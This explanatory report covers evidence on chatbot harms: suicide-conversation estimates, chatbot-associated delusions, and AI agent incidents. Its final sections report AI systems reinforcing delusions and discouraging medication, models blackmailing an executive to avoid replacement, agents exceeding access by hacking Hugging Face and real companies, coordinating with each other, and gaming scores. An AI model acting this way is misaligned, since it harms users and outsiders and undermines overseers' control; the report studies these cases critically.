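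But the 0.15% figure does not affect the falling rate. Mengesha and colleagues used the same percentage throughout, so if the true figure were 0.3%, the estimated numbers of conversations and undesired responses would both double, and the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%. Using a constant percentage also means that the estimated tripling of exposure reflects only growth in users, not any change between 2024 and 2025 in how likely people were to discuss suicide with a chatbot.

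The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's ratings of its own models. OpenAI published some of these ratings as charts or relative changes, so the team had to reconstruct the percentages. The ratings cover deliberately difficult conversations, and the rate of undesired responses in ordinary ones may have been well below 60%. If OpenAI chose the test conversations because an older model had handled them badly, the improvement would look larger than it was for most users. Models also tend to respond worse as a conversation gets longer, although OpenAI reports that later models have improved on this. Some users may also have stayed with an older model.

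The fall in the overall rate does not depend heavily on extending the ratings to other companies' chatbots. If ChatGPT accounted for 65% of the conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot stayed at 60% undesired responses, the overall rate would still have fallen, to about 42%. Things could still have got worse for a particular group while the average improved. Most of the widely reported suicides that people have linked to chatbots involved teenagers. Platforms where users talk to invented characters are popular with teenagers, and their chatbots tend to agree with them. The largest of these platforms, Character.AI, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for these platforms.

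Comparing whole years also hides when changes happened. On the team's assumptions, the rate did not improve until August 2025, while use kept growing. Their figures imply about 31,000 undesired responses a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, with a peak several times higher in the summer of 2025. Someone reading only the yearly totals would conclude that the harm was still increasing at the end of 2025, when by these estimates it had already dropped sharply. The paper acknowledges that its method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

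The estimate also counts responses rather than injuries, and a response that fails to suggest a helpline counts as much as one that encourages a suicide. It leaves out people whom a chatbot helped, though the team says a full analysis should consider harm avoided.

### What the 58.6% means

To allow for errors, the team gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. For an estimate of 4 million conversations, a factor of two means a 95% chance that the true number is between 2 million and 8 million. The team used a factor of two for the harm in each year and 1.5 for the exposure. A program then drew random values for all four numbers many times and classified each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. For self-driving cars, the weight on mitigating was 91%.

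With these inputs, the published formulas give a falling rate in about 82% of draws and a rising one in about 14%. The more evenly the draws are split, the more the program lowers the classifiable weight. Here it subtracts the rising share from the falling share, which leaves a little under 69%, and divides this between mitigating and escalating in proportion to their draws. Mitigating gets 58.6%, and the rest of the total becomes unclassifiable. This is a cautious way to present a weak result, but the 58.6% should not be read as the probability that the rate fell.

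The uncertainty factors are also rough judgements. The program draws the harm and the exposure independently, even though the team calculated the harm by multiplying the exposure by a share of undesired responses. An error in the number of users would change both by the same proportion and leave the rate unchanged, so the program includes some uncertainty that does not apply to the rate. It has no separate factor for the most important uncertainty, which is about OpenAI's ratings.

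### Why cyberattacks and deepfake scams were unclassifiable

The method works much less well for deliberate harms. Companies count car journeys and chatbot users for their own purposes, but criminals don't publish how many people they have tried to cheat, and most failed attempts go unreported.

Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial organisations suffered a data breach after a cyberattack that used AI. The best source, a yearly breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, showed a fall from 117 breaches to 50 among large financial organisations, but a rise from 927 to 1,300 in the financial sector as a whole. The fall could be noise, because Verizon did not know the size of the organisation for most of the sector's breaches, and the companies that supply its data change from year to year. No source separated attacks that used AI from the rest, so the team assumed that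 practically all sophisticated attacks now use it. Even then, they could not establish whether breaches of large organisations had risen or fallen. They also could not estimate the number of attempted attacks, which the calculation required as well.

There was some evidence about the harm from deepfake investment scams. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. But only the 2025 report had a section on AI, which linked about 4,400 of that year's complaints to AI, so there was no earlier figure to compare. Many victims also never complain. One estimate, from surveys between 2005 and 2017, is that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud report it to a government body or a consumer organisation. The AI Incident Database (AIID) did not show the scale of the harm either, because its 21 matching incidents from 2025 could represent anywhere from 23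 to 970,166 victims.

Exposure was even harder to measure. Security companies reported large increases in deepfakes, such as a fourfold rise worldwide from 2023 to 2024, but nobody had counted how many Americans saw a deepfake investment scam. The team thought exposure had probably grown faster than losses, which would make the trajectory mitigating. Because this was only a guess, they labeled the trajectory unclassifiable.

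A result that can't be classified can still show which data are missing. Financial organisations already report breaches to government authorities, which may have enough information to classify the cyberattacks. If the FBI's report for 2026 again includes a section on AI, researchers will be able to compare two years of complaints about AI-related investment fraud. They would still need a survey of how many people had encountered such a scam, including those who recognised it and lost nothing.

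## How did chatbot-related delusions go from conjecture to clinical evidence?

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, such as that a secret service is sending them messages through the television. Delusions are common in psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. They also occur in severe mania, in which people are elated or irritable and often barely sleep. The idea that chatbots might contribute to delusions began as one psychiatrist's guess in 2023. Since then, doctors have described patients, searched hospital records and tested how chatbots answer people who are becoming ill.

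### A guess without a case

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, experimented with ChatGPT after its release and suspected that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. He explained why in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, he argued that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this "cognitive dissonance" could trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, reports that he also hypothesized that the technology's complexity leaves room for paranoid explanations among users who don't understand it.

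Østergaard had no verified case, so he used hypothetical examples in his editorial. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a user stays up all night with the chatbot, comes up with a plan to save the planet from climate change and emails it to Al Gore. Østergaard did not estimate how often such delusions would occur, but he specified who was at risk, what would happen to them and how, which many warnings about AI do not do.

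### Letters, newspapers and a second editorial

Chatbot users, and especially their relatives, then began writing to Østergaard about similar experiences. In 2025 newspapers and magazines began covering the subject. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes two fatal cases. A 35-year-old man with severe mental illness believed he had found a sentient being named Juliet in ChatGPT and that OpenAI had taken her away from him. A 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness came to believe people around him were conspiring against him, and the chatbot apparently agreed. In many of the press stories, the conversations started harmlessly.

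By then there was a better account of the mechanism. Companies train chatbots partly on users' feedback, and users like agreement, so chatbots tend to flatter users and confirm what they say (sycophancy). Someone developing a delusion needs to have their beliefs questioned instead.

*Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* received Østergaard's second editorial on the subject, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), on 24 July 2025 and accepted it two days later. In it, he called for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use chatbots. He told his university that he was "quite certain" chatbots played a causal role, but that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it.

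Case reports were a sensible place to start because clinicians can take a full psychiatric history, which journalists rarely can. A man whose family calls him perfectly healthy may have had milder symptoms for years or been taking drugs.

### Ms. A and her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first case reports of chatbot-related delusions. Its subject, Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been psychotic or manic. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years before. Among other things, she wanted the chatbot to tell her whether there was an AI copy of him that she was "supposed to find".

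She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information. It warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also said "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and sure she could communicate with her brother.

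Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant, and she started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and returned to hospital for three days.

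Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient face a similar problem, and they often use the Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981. Answers to its ten questions add or subtract points. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful one. The scale wasn't designed for conversations, but five of its questions can help assess Ms. A.'s case. The table gives her case two scores, a strict one, which gives no points where another change could explain the result, and a generous one.

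| Question | Ms. A | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the problem start after the exposure? | Yes, within days | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | Yes, but she also got antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | Yes, but she had also lost sleep, restarted the stimulant and stopped the antipsychotic | 0 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Yes | −1 | −1 |
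| Does objective evidence confirm it? | Yes, psychiatrists examined her and read her chat logs | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 | 5 |

The other five questions add nothing to the score. There were no conclusive earlier reports, Ms. A had no similar reaction to an earlier chatbot, nobody gave her a placebo or varied the dose, and a blood test can't detect chatbot use. ChatGPT is therefore a possible cause on the strict reading and only just a probable one on the generous reading. The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala has a simpler system, which calls a cause "probable" only if other drugs or an illness are unlikely to explain the event. Her case would be "possible" under that system, since lack of sleep and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis.

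Even the timing is not entirely clear, because Ms. A may already have been forming the delusion when she asked about an AI that she was "supposed to find". The relapse is also weaker evidence than it looks. ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5 by then, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If sycophancy caused the first episode, it is odd that the second occurred with so little of it. Pierre and colleagues take this as support for the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental.

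The chat logs, however, suggest that the chatbot contributed to Ms. A's first episode. Pierre and colleagues could read the replies she received as her belief grew, whereas a doctor usually can't watch a drug act on a patient's mind. They concluded that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role", unlike a radio that a patient imagines is talking about him.

In nearly all the published cases, it is hard to assess how much exposure the person had to the chatbot. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which collects cases and commentaries, describes the exposure in one entry only as repeated, prolonged and immersive, with no systematic measurement. Even if researchers counted the hours, a link between longer sessions and worse delusions could run in either direction. People who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more, so they may spend longer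 with a chatbot, which is available at any hour.

### A man who refused his medication

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, June 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He talked at length with GPT-4o, which told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed."

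Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. But the chatbot also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused. A chatbot could therefore cause harm by delaying treatment, even if it played no part in starting the illness. This is also easier to investigate than whether a chatbot caused the illness, because doctors know what they prescribed and can ask the patient why he or she refused it.

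### Searching 54,000 patients' records

Case reports can't show how widespread a problem is, since doctors write up the cases they find remarkable. Østergaard therefore led a search of the records of a whole psychiatric service, which treats patients from a Danish region of 1.4 million people. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how he and two colleagues, Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen, went about it:

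1. They took the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had contact with the service between September 2022 and June 2025. These contained more than ten million notes.
2. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, such as "ChatJPT", which they had asked ChatGPT to suggest. This turned up 181 notes on 126 patients.
3. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all the notes, looking for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to symptoms, and discussed cases where they disagreed.

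The team found possible harm in 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five, where chatbot use included counting calories. Mania, obsessions, depression and other categories had fewer than five patients each. The team also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

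The records don't show what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot. The criteria were also broad and could include cases where the chatbot was merely the object of a delusion. A patient who thought ChatGPT was spying on him might count even if ChatGPT had never encouraged the idea. Privacy rules kept the team from describing individual cases, so outsiders can't score them the way they can score Ms. A's case.

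The count of 38 patients is not a prevalence estimate either, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Claude. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. That is plausible, though some of the 38 may not be cases of harm. Notes mentioning chatbots became more common over the period, and he attributes part of the rise in harmful cases to greater awareness among staff.

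### The Vanderbilt comparison

In October 2026, an American team published a similar search that added comparison groups. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, started with 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The team searched the notes for AI-related words, kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. This left 73 patients, whom they sorted into three groups.

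| Group | Patients | Median age | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 27.5 | 17 (61%) |
| AI in a delusion, without documented chatbot use | 28 | 36.5 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 29 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Age alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the neutral group, which was about as young. But the difference could also come from what doctors ask. Those who see someone with a first psychosis ask in detail about the preceding weeks, while those treating a man who has had schizophrenia for 15 years may not ask what he does on his phone. Chatbots would then appear more often in the notes of first-episode patients even if they affected both kinds of patient equally.

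Everyone in the comparison had psychosis and a mention of AI in their notes, so the study can't show whether chatbot users develop psychosis more often than people who don't use chatbots. Answering that would require following both groups from before anyone fell ill and matching them on sleep, drug use and earlier symptoms.

Of the 28 patients in the first group, 24 had their documented interaction after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this timing fits the model's record of sycophancy but does not prove that GPT-4o was responsible. The period after the release was longer than the one before it, and the number of ChatGPT users grew several times over.

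### What OpenAI's 0.07% measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also contained the company's self-harm figures, estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin convert the user figure to 560,000 people a week.

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people a week is based on signs of psychosis in conversations, whatever the cause, so it does not measure how many people ChatGPT has made psychotic. It could include someone who had schizophrenia before ChatGPT existed and now tells it about the voices he hears. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, more than four times OpenAI's share, so the figure could be this high even if no chatbot had ever harmed anyone. A low figure would not prove that chatbots are safe either,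 since someone could become deluded without writing anything that OpenAI's system recognised.

OpenAI acknowledges that false positives are another problem. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition, and a test flags 99% of people who have it and 0.1% of people who don't. Among a million people, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates in the post, and it warns that its estimates "may change materially".

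Bergson and colleagues' prevalence estimate of 0.013% (28 of 215,712 patients) is close to OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages, but this is probably a coincidence. They write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but they counted patients whose notes over more than three years described harm from a chatbot, while OpenAI counted messages with signs of illness from any cause. The Danish team's 38 patients were 0.07% of those whose records it searched, and the match with another OpenAI figure is probably a coincidence too.

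### How chatbots answer someone who is becoming ill

Researchers can test part of the mechanism without patients by writing the patient's side of the conversation. Yeung and colleagues did this in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), with simulated users whose delusions escalated. In one conversation, the chatbot responded well by refusing to be the user's soulmate, recognising that "joining me in my world" might mean suicide, and repeatedly urging the user to get help. In another, the user disguised plans for a cult as plans for a commune, and every model did badly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that the chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the simulated users expressed only indirectly, and early in an illness such indirect signs may be the only ones in the conversation.

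For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues wrote 30 messages in the voice of a stressed, isolated man who sleeps badly and slowly becomes psychotic. The AI becomes part of his delusions. They sent one message a day to each of 15 models in November and December 2025. Four psychology students rated every reply on a scale from naive engagement to a stable clinical view of the man's condition. The table shows the results for six of the models.

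| Model | First treated the problem as clinical | First advised using the chatbot less or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | Never |

A model could recognise the illness without advising the man to step away. GPT-5.1 Instant eventually took a stable clinical view but kept presenting itself as his helper. Sterna and colleagues regard Claude Haiku 4.5's warning as premature, because on day 3 the man had reported only mild oddities, and talk of illness might put off a person in that state and lead them to stop confiding in anyone.

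Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have given different days. The script was also fixed, so the man got worse no matter what the chatbot replied. The test shows which models go along with delusions, but not whether going along with them makes anyone sicker. *AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer by examining how delusion-related language develops over a conversation, although language is only a proxy for belief. It found that this pattern weakened substantially when the chatbot adapted its replies to a running score of the user's language.

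Newer models seem to do better, at least in tests. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-4o scored 45.4 and 36.7 on two measures of delusion-linked behaviour, compared with 13.9 and 1.2 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported in 2025 that an update raised GPT-5's compliance with its standards in difficult mental health conversations from 27% to 92%, according to its own automated tests. Clinicians found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, a much smaller improvement, though measured against a different model. If sycophancy causes delusions, new cases per user should fall as people move to the newer models, which hospitals could check.

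### Three claims about cause

"AI psychosis" can suggest that a chatbot caused the illness, so *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Neither term is an official diagnosis. It also helps to separate three claims that need different evidence.

The best-supported claim is that chatbots reinforce delusions people already have. Chat logs show this happening. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) summarises a conversation in which a user who believed that the AI was sentient brought articles and friends' accounts that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that discovering the AI's sentience had put them in danger. At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues classified 18 of their 28 cases as "amplifier" cases, in which a chatbot worsened existing symptoms. The logs can't show how strong a delusion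 would have become without the chatbot, since many people with delusions become more convinced without anyone agreeing with them.

A stronger claim is that chatbots can bring on an episode in someone vulnerable. Ms. A fits this description, but her sleep loss, stimulant use and self-described tendency to "magical thinking" could also explain her illness without the chatbot. The 17 first psychotic episodes at Vanderbilt are limited evidence for the claim, because a first psychotic episode may not be a person's first psychiatric problem. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, and only three were "catalyst" cases, in which a chatbot triggered new symptoms in someone previously healthy. The claim is plausible, but nobody has yet compared vulnerable people who use chatbots with similar people who do not.

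The strongest claim is that chatbots can cause psychosis in people with no vulnerability to it. The clearest possible example is a Danish student in his twenties, whose psychiatrists described his case in August 2026. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. He gave ChatGPT some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He contacted several politicians. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout, and he and his psychiatrists agree that he would not have fallen ill without it.

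They may be right, but they concede that they can't know what would have happened otherwise. Several of his relatives were seriously ill and he was finishing his thesis. Manic illness often begins in early adulthood, so a clean record at his age doesn't rule out a hidden predisposition. He also kept using ChatGPT in hospital, and his symptoms began to ease even as it went on confirming his ideas. This doesn't fit well with a simple account in which the chatbot's agreement kept the illness going. Also, no case could support the claim if becoming psychotic counts as proof that someone was vulnerable all along. Researchers would have to define vulnerability beforehand, for instance as a family history or earlier symptoms, and then look for cases without it.

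### Radios, satellites and chatbots

Sceptics can reply that ill people have always drawn new technology into their delusions. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* traces this back more than a century, and in recent decades patients have believed that websites and satellites were controlling them. On this view, chatbots do not cause psychosis any more than satellites do. A man who would once have heard messages on the radio now gets them from ChatGPT, and only the content of his delusions has changed.

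Some of the evidence fits this well. The Vanderbilt team found 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened, and another 28 whose delusions involved AI but who had no documented chatbot use. In six cases in the first group, the chatbot was mainly the object of the delusion.

Hudon and Stip answer in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025) that chatbots differ from earlier technology because they reply, mirror the user's mood and are always available. GPT-4o did tell Shah and Morrin's patient that he was joining a lineage of artists and prophets, while people who believed the radio called them prophets had imagined the message. This is a good reason to reject the comparison with earlier technology in cases that, like his, have chat logs. But Hudon and Stip make no causal claim, and even if chatbots contribute to delusions in a new way,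 that would not necessarily mean more illness.

If chatbots only supply new content for delusions, the number of people who become psychotic each year should stay about the same, while more of them talk about AI. If chatbots bring on episodes that would not otherwise have happened, first episodes should become more common among heavy users than among similar people who rarely use them. The difference may be too small to notice in national statistics, particularly if cannabis use or diagnostic habits change at the same time. A study that recorded people's chatbot use before they became ill would have a better chance of detecting it.

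## How did warnings about AI agents become incident reports?

Warnings about AI agents began about 15 years before Østergaard's editorial on chatbots and delusions, when nobody could yet build such agents. In 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute reported that agents had broken into strangers' computers or tried to deceive strangers without being told to.

### A chess robot that breaks into computers

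In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal was to win at chess. He predicted that without special precautions it would resist being switched off, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. A robot that planned well enough would do these things without being programmed to, because it couldn't win games while switched off and would find better moves with more computing power.

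The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He reasoned that some intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal, so very different systems should tend to take them. He called this instrumental convergence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he discussed goals whose wording doesn't match what their author wanted. For example, a machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

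An agent with a harmless task might therefore take what it needs from people who never agreed to help, or satisfy the wording of the task while defeating its purpose. Neither prediction requires the agent to be malicious or have secret goals. Omohundro and Bostrom did not say how often this would happen or which precautions would be enough. A well-behaved agent wouldn't refute Omohundro, since its makers might have taken the right precautions.

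### Boats, bricks and a test that failed to start

The warning about badly worded goals was the first to be backed by evidence, which came from games and simulations. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets again and again. Its boat caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

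Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began collecting such cases in 2018. By 2020, when she and her colleagues published *Specification gaming*, the list had about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the arm turned the red brick over instead of stacking it.

The collection shows that this kind of failure is common across many designs, but not how often it occurs, because people submitted the striking cases and nobody counted the systems that did what their designers wanted. The failures were harmless because the programs could only act inside a game or a laboratory.

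A case from 2024 came closer to Omohundro's prediction. OpenAI gave its model o1-preview a hacking exercise, but the machine it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model looked around the network, gained access to the computer running the test, and used it to get the answer. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but noted in the *o1 System Card* (2024) that it had elements of instrumental convergence. When the model couldn't reach its goal in the intended way, it acquired more access and used that to reach the goal another way.

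### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would deliberately harm someone to achieve a goal. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. In the best-known scenario, nobody suggests blackmail to the model, but it learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon.

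Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In variations of the scenario, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the firm's new strategy could be enough to produce blackmail. When neither was present, no model blackmailed anyone. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced but did not eliminate it.

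In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Laboratory results might therefore understate what a model would do outside the laboratory. But the researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so whatever led the model to one of them may also have affected its behaviour.

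Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. The emails put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side, and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A real employee's inbox contains thousands of irrelevant messages, and an employee who objects to a decision can usually argue with someone. The 96% blackmail rate therefore measures behaviour in one carefully built situation, and the team knew of no real case of such blackmail at the time.

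### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and admirers concluded that she had invented a name for it. She may have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied those of the trainers.

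Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers don't share. They argued that researchers relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper comparison conditions, and described models as having wants and beliefs without a clear theory of what those words meant. Some researchers also built contrived situations that pushed a model towards the behaviour they were looking for. These problems don't show that scheming is impossible, and the critics wanted researchers to keep studying it with better experiments.

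The objection about comparison conditions applies less to the blackmail experiment, because the blackmail stopped when Lynch and colleagues removed its supposed causes. The objection about contrived situations is harder to answer, because an experiment can show that a threat of replacement leads a model to blackmail someone in an invented firm without showing that real firms ever create similar conditions.

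### A volunteer rejects an agent's code

One of the first well-known cases outside a laboratory resembled the blackmail experiment. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular charting tool Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's code change for a simple task that the project had reserved for human beginners. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

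The agent attacked Shambaugh's reputation without breaking into anything. The person who ran it later came forward anonymously, said nobody had asked it to attack him, and published its instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

Bostrom's argument fits reasonably well, since a human stood between the agent and its goal and the agent put pressure on him. But the instructions also explain a lot. An agent that imitates an opinionated programmer might write an angry post because angry programmers do, without any plan to get its code accepted. Outsiders also could not confirm that the anonymous owner did not help write the post.

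### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The case that drew the most attention began in July 2026 with ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test on agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between 8 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the servers that handle the site's datasets. Hugging Face had nothing to do with the test.

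The agents also reached a customer's system at the cloud company Modal Labs. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the system was connected to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. Both targets had some bearing on the agents' task, so they weren't random.

Early accounts described agents that were "hyper-focused" on solving the test, and the obvious interpretation was that they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at its offices. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one works at the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. iTnews put it more bluntly in its headline,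 *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

Either motive would fit the early warnings. An agent that steals the answers gets a high score without doing the work, much like the boat in the lagoon. An agent that studies the scoring gathers information it could use to raise its score or avoid losing it. In both cases, the agent uses other people's servers as a means to its goal. But the early arguments mostly concerned a single system with a single goal, and they barely covered what happened next, when about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and many joined an attack that others had begun.

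Other explanations can't fully replace this one. The task was to exploit software, so attacking computers was a smaller step than it would have been for an agent sorting invoices. OpenAI has also conceded that it missed warning signs. iTnews reports that agents had used a similar message board during training in May, about seven weeks before the breach. But the agents had to get past restrictions to reach Hugging Face, and nobody had left a connection open by mistake. OpenAI attributed the attack to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the agents pursued their goal in ways the company had not intended.

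METR (2026) mostly investigated the week from 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, which might show how the agents came to behave this way. METR took no payment, but it depended on OpenAI for access. By late September OpenAI had notified the Australian government about the Medicare portal, along with more than 100 other organisations its models might have affected.

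### Anthropic changes its account

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents, involving six runs. It announced them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, Claude had to break into an invented company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests.

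- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the invented one. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
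- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

None of these companies had given permission. But Anthropic's prompts had also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this should not be read as a harm rate, because Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and has not said in how many Claude had it. The search also missed some runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

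In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, Claude was wrong about where it was but otherwise did what the exercise required. Tim Hua objected on the forum LessWrong the same day. According to MINT Research's summary, he argued that all three models had rationalised their actions and that Anthropic should have examined their internal states before deciding what they believed.

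Anthropic largely accepted this view. On 31 August it acknowledged two alignment problems as well as the operational one. In a longer assessment published in September, it described the two as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also wrote there that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of what Claude said.

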